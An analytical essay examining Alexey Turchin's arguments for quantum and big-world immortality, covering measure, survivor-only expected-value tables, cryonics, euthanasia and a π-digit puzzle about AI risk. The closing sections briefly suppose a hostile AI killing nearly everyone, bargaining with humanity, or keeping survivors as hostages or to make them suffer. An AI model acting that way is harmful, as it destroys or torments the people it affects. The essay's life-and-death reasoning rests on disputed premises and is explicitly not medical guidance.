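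He still thinks the absurdity is a problem for his critics, because they are the ones who insist on multiplying value by measure. It isn't a problem for Mallah, who counts the total amount of consciousness regardless of whose it is. Blows to the head don't add to that total, and forgetting a diagnosis doesn't cure anyone. The absurd result follows only if you multiply value by measure and also assume, as Turchin does, that a person's measure grows whenever more minds match theirs.

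### Counting only the survivors

Turchin's fallback is to ignore absolute measure and compare only the outcomes in which the person is alive. He gives an example of a deadly gamble with three outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existence | 0.9 | Ignored | None |
| Winning | 0.09 | +$1,000 | +$90 |
| Serious loss, such as an injury | 0.01 | −$100,000 | −$1,000 |

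The sum is −$910, so the gamble is bad even for someone who gives no weight to death. Strictly, if only survivors count, their probabilities should add up to 1, so the sum should be divided by 0.1. That gives −$9,100 and the same decision.

The example doesn't test the fallback, however, because treating death as worth zero also gives −$910. The two methods can give different advice when the alternative is worth something. Suppose Bob can either keep $500 for certain or enter the deadly lottery, this time with no risk of injury. If death counts as zero, the lottery is worth $100 and Bob should keep the $500, but if only survivors count, it is worth $1,000 and he should enter. Anyone who finds that advice unacceptable has a reason to reject the fallback, since accepting it requires already agreeing with Turchin that the deaths of copies can be ignored.

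The fallback also doesn't remove the trick with the forgotten diagnosis. It uses the ratio of ill survivors to healthy ones, and forgetting the diagnosis changes that ratio if it merges the patient with healthy people.

### Which driver am I?

If there are a million drivers at the blind bend and lorries block all but one of the roads, each driver should conclude that they are almost certainly about to hit a lorry, since none can tell which road they are on. On this objection, one lucky driver is no more reassuring than one winning ticket in a million-ticket lottery.

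Defenders of quantum immortality have an answer to this that defenders of big world immortality lack. O'Brien explains that the survivors of an ordinary disaster belong to a group who were all present beforehand, most of whom died. In a quantum branching there may be no such group. One person exists before the event, and afterwards there is a living successor in one branch and a body in the other. That person would be wrong to wonder beforehand whether they were the doomed one, because there was only one of them.

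The philosopher David Lewis held instead that two people were there all along, indistinguishable until they diverged. O'Brien argues that this requires a hidden fact about who is who, beyond everything physical and psychological, and that the many-worlds theorists he is criticising don't believe in such facts. He also limits his defence to idealised cases in which death comes at the moment of branching, because otherwise the observer could already be on the doomed branch for a time without knowing it.

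Neither part of this defence carries over to a big world. The million drivers were in different places all along, and a body's location is an ordinary physical fact. The lorries were also in position before anyone reached the bend, so there is always an interval in which a driver is already doomed and doesn't know it. Mallah adds that each person's choices affect only the copy on their own planet. A driver who brakes protects only that driver, so normal reasoning about risk applies. Big world immortality may have an advantage in its physics, but it is much more vulnerable to this objection than quantum immortality.

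Turchin could reply that if identity is only information, the driver is at all of the million places. In that case the driver will be alive on one road and dead on 999,999. Concluding "I will find myself on the clear road" requires identifying with all the drivers before the bend and only with the survivor after it. Mallah allows people to say that consciousness follows every path or none, provided they don't switch between definitions halfway.

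### Why an immortal should expect to be old

If people live forever, almost all of their moments come after a normal lifespan would have ended. Mallah argues that the probability of finding oneself at an ordinary age would then be zero, and that since we do find ourselves at ordinary ages, we are not immortal. Tegmark made a similar point, writing that if the argument for quantum immortality were flawless, "I should expect to be the oldest guy on the planet".

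The argument doesn't rule out an endless but rapidly thinning line of survivors. If half of all centenarians die each year, their remaining lives average about 1.4 years, even if the line never ends. Moments of extreme age are then rare, so being forty is unsurprising. But this explanation weights moments by their measure, as Turchin's critics argued we should. Mallah adds that a life isn't meaningfully immortal if its later years have almost no measure.

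The writer Paul Almond made a related argument, comparing the survivor to Sleeping Beauty, the subject of a well-known probability puzzle. In the version Turchin describes, two copies of her wake on Monday and one on Tuesday, so if she doesn't know the day, she should think Monday more likely. Almond inferred that as observers become fewer, the probability of being one of them falls. Turchin replies that a person facing death, unlike Sleeping Beauty, knows what time it is, at least until brain damage makes them forget.

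A position can still be evidence when one already knows it. A passenger randomly assigned to row 3 has some reason to think that the aircraft is small. Age can be evidence in the same way only if something about it resembles random assignment. Every immortal is forty at some point, and one who reasons like Mallah at that age will be wrong. Mallah accepts this but says that such mistaken moments make up a zero share of the total.

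Turchin would have difficulty disputing the sampling assumption, because he defended a very similar one in April 2025. In a LessWrong post, he treated the time on his clock, 15:14, as a random sample. From this he calculated a 50% chance that a day lasts between about 15 and 30 hours, a range that includes the true figure of 24. He used his birthday to estimate that a year has about 500 days. He concluded that people can learn something useful by treating themselves as random samples, but left open whether they can predict the end of humanity this way.

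One commenter had a website generate a random word and got "mosaic", which has six letters. Doubling six gives the number of months in a year. The commenter argued that since a word has nothing to do with months, passing such a test shows only that the number wasn't extreme. Others said that nobody can tell whether they are typical without data about other people.

If Turchin is right and the commenters are wrong, his method can be applied to age. The chance of living past a given age is then a person's current age divided by that age. A forty-year-old would have a 50% chance of living past 80, a 1% chance of living past 4,000 and no chance of living forever.

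### Whether survival could be evidence

Tegmark says that someone who survived a long series of quantum suicide experiments would have good evidence for many-worlds. Papineau disagrees, because the survivor learns that *they* survived, which was no more likely with many worlds than with one. Mallah gives an example in which 200 people out of ten billion each face a one-half chance of death. About 100 survive, so the chance of being one of those survivors is about 100 in ten billion on either theory.

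Turchin objects that Mallah stops after one round. After twenty rounds, the expected number of survivors is 200/2²⁰, or about 1 in 5,200. Turchin gives 1 in 4,096 because of rounding. A single world would probably have no survivors, but with many worlds there are certain to be some somewhere. He infers that a survivor's existence would be evidence for a larger reality.

Bostrom warns against this mistake. In a big enough world, somebody is certain to survive *somewhere*, but the survivor has observed that somebody survived *here*, and the chance of that is about 1 in 5,200 whether or not other worlds exist. Mallah allows one exception. If the survivor were the only observer who had ever lived, a single world would probably have ended up with no observers, so the survivor's continued existence would favour many-worlds. Even then, another round would halve the survivor's measure again.

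O'Brien holds that anyone who accepts Papineau's argument should also give up a popular explanation of why the constants of nature suit life. Many physicists explain this by supposing that there are many universes, most of them lifeless, and that we could only have found ourselves in a habitable one. The philosopher Roger White objects that other universes do not make *this* one more likely to be habitable, and Papineau's argument has the same form as White's.

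One difference is that the experimenter existed before the experiment and could have died in it, while nobody existed before the constants took their values. O'Brien replies that this distinction relies on a questionable notion of personal identity. In a big world, it requires only that the experimenters were separate people in separate places, so Papineau's argument works there without that notion.

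Turchin proposes a non-violent test of big world immortality, which is to live to about 140. The oldest person on record died at 122, and about half of centenarians die within a year. At that rate, roughly one centenarian in a trillion would reach 140. If someone did, a falsified birth certificate or an unknown biological advantage would be a far more likely explanation than a survivor's luck in a vast universe.

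## What Turchin says follows in practice

Turchin's definition of immortality requires only that another moment of experience always follows, and that moment could be terrible. His practical advice is mostly about how to avoid surviving badly.

### Endless decline

David Lewis raised the worst possibility in a 2001 lecture, "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?". According to the University of Manchester's *David Lewis science fiction part 2*, Lewis agreed with the immortalists that, if many-worlds is true, people should always expect to survive. But most real dangers can also injure people without killing them. Suppose a crash kills 90% of a driver's copies, maims 9% and leaves 1% unhurt. Nine in ten of the survivors are maimed, and they face the next danger in that condition. Von Fintel, in *Many worlds*, quotes Lewis's conclusion that we should mostly expect "cumulative deterioration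 that stops just short of death". Lewis rejected many-worlds, but the worry applies equally to a big world.

A reply on the University of Illinois' *Quantum Suicide?* page assured a worried reader that nothing in quantum mechanics favours misery over any other state. That is true of the branches as a whole, but Lewis was concerned only with the branches in which the person survives, and injury may be common in those.

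Aranyosi (2012), in *Should we fear quantum torment?*, responded to Lewis's worry, and Turchin quotes three of his replies. The first is that consciousness has to continue, not just life, so the relevant branching happens before a person blacks out, and someone in the path of a car should expect it to miss rather than expect to wake up mangled. The second is that severe brain damage also reduces the capacity to suffer. The third is that people who come out of a coma remember almost nothing, so Aranyosi expects at worst "one extremely brief moment of possibly painful self-awareness".

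The point about blacking out applies only to injuries that would knock a person out. Turchin objects that cancer, paralysis, depression and locked-in syndrome can all leave someone fully conscious. Forgetting the pain later is also limited comfort, because the person still suffers at the time.

*Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) treats the problem as one of individuation, or which future being counts as the same person. It draws on Robert Nozick's theory that your future self is whoever continues you most closely. On this theory, a maimed survivor might not be you while a healthier one exists, but once the healthier ones have died, the theory no longer gives a reason to think the maimed survivor isn't you.

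Turchin thinks endless decline is unlikely for a different reason. Once the chance of lingering by ordinary luck becomes tiny enough, most of the remaining survivors will have been rescued, even if rescue is very improbable. A patient still alive centuries after he should have died is more likely to have been cured by aliens, revived from cryonic storage or woken up in a simulation than to have lingered by luck. The rescuer may be cruel. Turchin writes that an AI that tortures people forever is improbable, but that being kept alive by one could be among the likelier ways to survive almost eternally in human form.

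One reader of Turchin's paper became so frightened that they asked for help on LessWrong, in *Looking for answers about quantum immortality*. In the most useful answer, a commenter asked which route to a distant future requires the least luck. If a train leaves someone barely alive, they need another miracle each year to stay alive. If a person on the brink of death has a 1% chance of surviving each year and a frail but stable person has a 50% chance, their chances of surviving ten years are 10⁻²⁰ and about 10⁻³. Cryonic revival might need only one piece of luck, so the commenter thought it was far more likely than constant near-death. This argument works well against Lewis's picture of a person who is always about to die, but less well against a miserable condition that is medically stable.

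Another commenter had bought cryonics insurance mainly out of fear of this outcome, but no longer worried about it. They argued that only the few circuits needed for consciousness have to survive by luck, while the rest of the brain decays as usual, and with it the capacity for pain. The result would resemble going under anaesthetic without fully losing consciousness. This is speculative, and nerve damage can cause chronic pain as well as numbness.

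Turchin said in the thread that he too had realised, after his first excitement, that the idea implied possible eternal suffering. He expected technology that would extend life and reduce pain within a hundred years, and advised the reader to seek professional help if thoughts of non-existence persisted.

### The case for cryonics

In Turchin's example, cryonics has a 0.1% chance of working, and a person has a one-in-a-million chance of living to 2100 without it. Of a million copies who sign up, about 1,000 are revived and one reaches 2100 unaided. If some copy is certain to be alive in 2100, that copy is about 99.9% likely to be a revived one. Turchin has only 0.5 credence in multiverse immortality, so he puts the overall chance of revival at 50%, which is 500 times the original figure. The chance rises only because the calculation leaves out the 998,999 copies who die.

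The preprint of Turchin's paper adds a calculation of whether signing up for cryonics is worth the cost, this time with a 1% chance of revival. It assigns +10,000 to revival, −1,000 to non-existence, −1,000,000 to eternal suffering, and a cost of 1,000 to signing up. In every million timelines, one person survives in eternal suffering whether or not they signed up, and cryonics revives 10,000 others.

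If immortality is false, everyone counts, including the dead. Signing up then scores −1,000 − 1 + 100 − 990 = −1,891, compared with −1,001 for not signing up. If immortality is true, only survivors count. Without cryonics the sole survivor is the one who suffers, but with it 10,000 of the 10,001 survivors are revived, which gives:

0.9999 × 10,000 − 0.0001 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 ≈ +8,900

| | Without cryonics | With cryonics |
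|---|---|---|
| Immortality is false | −1,001 | −1,891 |
| Immortality is true | −1,000,000 | about +8,900 |
| Credence of 0.5 | about −500,500 | about +3,500 |

The preprint gives −100 and −510 instead of the two positive figures. It treats a 0.01% chance of losing 1,000,000 as an expected loss of 10,000, when the correct figure is 100, and it omits the price of signing up. On his own assumptions, Turchin's case is therefore stronger than he realised.

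On these numbers, cryonics is the better choice for anyone whose credence in immortality is above about 0.09%. The threshold is so low because the penalty for eternal suffering is huge. If eternal suffering were only as bad as non-existence, the threshold would be about 8%. Turchin's credence of 50% would still exceed that, but a sceptic at 1% would have no reason to sign up. A larger penalty would lower the threshold further, and nothing in the argument determines how large the penalty should be.

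The calculation is also in tension with Turchin's dismissal of measure. One copy per million suffers in both columns. Signing up for cryonics adds 10,000 happier survivors, which only makes the sufferer a smaller share of the total. Turchin therefore needs the sufferer's share of survivors to matter a great deal and the survivors' share of all copies not to matter at all. This is consistent with his proposal to count only survivors, but anyone who rejects that proposal has to use the top row, where cryonics does worse.

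A big world creates another difficulty, because distant copies who sign up for cryonics will do so whatever the local person decides. One possible answer is updateless decision theory, in which people choose the policy that works best across all possible histories, so that one person's decision stands for the decisions of everyone who reasons the same way. Turchin uses the theory to argue for cryonics, but the benefit he mentions is the more ordinary one that extra customers would pay for better research.

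### Suicide, euthanasia and medical treatment

Turchin draws conclusions about several life-and-death choices. All of them depend on disputed premises about copies, identity and measure, and none is medical guidance.

Turchin opposes suicide whether or not the argument is correct. He considers it very bad if the argument is correct, because it would probably cause injury, and still bad if the argument is false. He calls the name "quantum suicide" inappropriate, perhaps irresponsible, because it might suggest to a vulnerable person that suicide leads to immortality. Papineau, from the opposing side, also argues that we have no reason to risk death, even if every outcome happens. Someone having suicidal thoughts can get help from a doctor or a crisis line.

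Multiverse immortality makes the most difference to Turchin's view of euthanasia. If it is false, he rates euthanasia as good for a terminally ill patient because it ends their suffering. If it is true, he rates euthanasia as very bad because the patient would experience only a failed procedure, followed by further pain and their relatives' distress. But in that case, a patient who refuses euthanasia also never reaches the end of the illness. Turchin therefore has to show that surviving a failed procedure is worse than surviving the illness, which he mostly assumes rather than argues for.

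Turchin prefers to combine euthanasia with cryopreservation, which is called cryothanasia. He expects the patient's most likely next experience to be waking up when a cure exists. If big world immortality is false, cryothanasia has the same effect as euthanasia, except for whatever small chance cryonics has of working.

Turchin also argues that a cancer patient who believes in multiverse immortality should prefer risky surgery, ending in either remission or death, to long chemotherapy. The patient would experience only the remission, whereas chemotherapy might leave them alive but badly damaged. Suppose surgery cures half of patients and kills the rest, while chemotherapy saves 80%. Ignoring the deaths makes surgery look like a certain cure, but if the argument is false, the patient has given up an 80% chance of living for a 50% chance. Real surgery can also leave people alive and disabled,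 an outcome Turchin stresses when discussing other dangers but omits here.

Turchin recognises that belief in immortality could make people careless, for example about wearing seat belts. But his reasoning gives them a motive to be careful, since someone who expects to survive a crash can still be injured in it.

### Plan D

Turchin doesn't recommend relying on multiverse immortality. He ranked it as Plan D in *The map of quantum big world immortality*, behind life extension, cryonics and digital immortality, and kept that order in 2018. Plan A is to stay alive until a beneficial AI can defeat ageing. Surviving that long might require only modest luck, such as living to 90 instead of dying at 50. The effort is worthwhile even if multiverse immortality is false.

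Plan C, digital immortality, means leaving enough information about yourself for a future AI to reconstruct you. Some of the information will be missing, and Turchin takes up a proposal by Almond to fill the gaps at random. If 1,000 bits are missing, only about one random attempt in 10³⁰¹ will be exactly right. Turchin argues that the wrong attempts are exact reconstructions of other people who lived in other universes, and that attempts made in those universes will sometimes produce you. He calls this cross-resurrection and concludes that the total measure of resurrections is as high as if nobody had to guess.

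This works only if other universes make enough similar attempts, and only on the copy-friendly view. If multiverse immortality is false, Turchin rates both cryonics and digital immortality as neutral. They might still work, but nothing guarantees that anyone will experience their success.

### Surviving a catastrophe

Turchin suggests that multiverse immortality would seem to protect groups whose members live or die together, such as a submarine crew. An accident would probably kill everyone on board, so any crew member who survives is likely to find that the whole ship has survived. He also suggests that living near a likely nuclear target could be "protection" against nuclear war, because a resident who is still alive will usually find that no war has happened. Living there doesn't make war any less likely, but it does make the resident less likely to survive one.

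Some people have explained the lack of a nuclear war in the same way. Turchin doubts this, because a third world war would probably leave survivors, who could observe that it had happened.

He also considers the possibility of being the only person left alive, but thinks an individual would more often survive along with the rest of humanity. Suppose an asteroid kills everyone except one random person out of eight billion. A given individual is that person in only one such world in eight billion, so they probably survive in far more worlds that the asteroid missed. Turchin calls survival in other worlds a Plan D for humanity as well, after preventing catastrophes, building refuges and leaving traces of civilisation for others to find.

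His strangest proposal is a bargain in which a hostile AI would kill everyone instantly with a probability of 0.99 and otherwise leave humanity unharmed. The AI would achieve 99% of its goal. Humans would lose nothing if they count only the worlds they survive in, but if they count the others too, they face a 99% chance of extinction.

### A digit of π and the risk from AI

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, devised a puzzle about what believers in quantum immortality should expect if AI is likely to kill everyone. Miller and Turchin discussed it in their 2024 post and in an article (Turchin and Miller 2025).

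Before going to sleep, a person guesses the tenth digit of π, which they don't know. Seven quantum coins land during the night. The person lives if the guess was right, which has a 10% chance, or if all seven coins come up heads, which has a 1 in 128 chance. Otherwise they die in their sleep. Given that they wake up, the probability that the guess was right is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) ≈ 93.4%

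Being 93% confident in the guess is reasonable after waking up in the morning. But a believer in quantum immortality is already certain of waking up, and so, it seems, should be just as confident before going to sleep. That looks absurd, since the digit is the same in every branch and the person has learned nothing about it. One could argue instead that the guess is 90% likely to be wrong, and that if it is, the person will survive because of the coins. On that reasoning, the coins are the more likely cause of survival.

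The guess stands for the possibility that AI is less dangerous than pessimists think, and the coins stand for extraordinary luck. The answer could affect investments. Investors benefit from a long-term holding only if they survive, and shares in AI companies may do especially well if humanity survives a very powerful AI by luck.

Miller and Turchin offer three options. The first is to give up on estimating such probabilities, or to ignore quantum immortality. The second is to accept that believing in quantum immortality really does let a person predict a digit of π. The third is to accept a "future anthropic shadow", meaning that events which will help a person survive are more likely to show up in their world already. Their example is a rising risk of war over Taiwan, which could cut the supply of chips and slow AI development. They find the first two options so unsatisfactory that they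 want people to take the third seriously. The evidence for it is thin, and they themselves note that Nvidia looked set to make three million of its H100 AI chips in 2024.

One commenter said that the probability jumps from 10% to 93.4% on waking, and that repeated trials would confirm both figures. The person has about a 10.7% chance of waking up, so waking up is evidence about the guess. The 10% and 93.4% figures conflict only if survival is assumed to be certain.

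Another commenter compared believing in quantum immortality to hearing from a reliable genie that you will live forever. You would then assign a higher probability to anything that makes living forever more likely, perhaps including a war over Taiwan, without needing a special theory. Turchin liked the comparison but wanted a stronger conclusion, namely that he is more likely to have been born in a world where life extension is developing and AI is easy to make safe. He conceded that a simple Bayesian update doesn't support this.

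A third commenter mocked the reasoning by applying it to fedoras. Someone who has never received a fedora could claim that they can experience only branches in which they never receive one, and their whole life so far would fit the theory. Turchin replied that this theory is more complicated than his and has no direct connection to many-worlds.

The most developed objection was that identity follows a causal path. If so, quantum immortality would have no effect until the moment of death, so it could not change the digit or the chance of a war before then. Turchin called this a serious counterargument, and said he had invented path-dependent identity himself as a reply to Miller. He worried that it requires a hidden fact about each observer that nobody could learn from the observer's present state. The commenter answered that this fact is the observer's causal history, which is ordinary and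 physical. This reply is convincing, but only defenders of quantum immortality can use it.

Even if the argument about survival succeeds, it offers little reassurance about AI. The follow-up post *Quantum immortality and AI risk* considers an AI that kills everyone except the observer. The observer might survive by accident in the ruins, or the AI might keep them as a hostage, for experiments or for a future bargain with aliens. The AI might also preserve many people to make them suffer.
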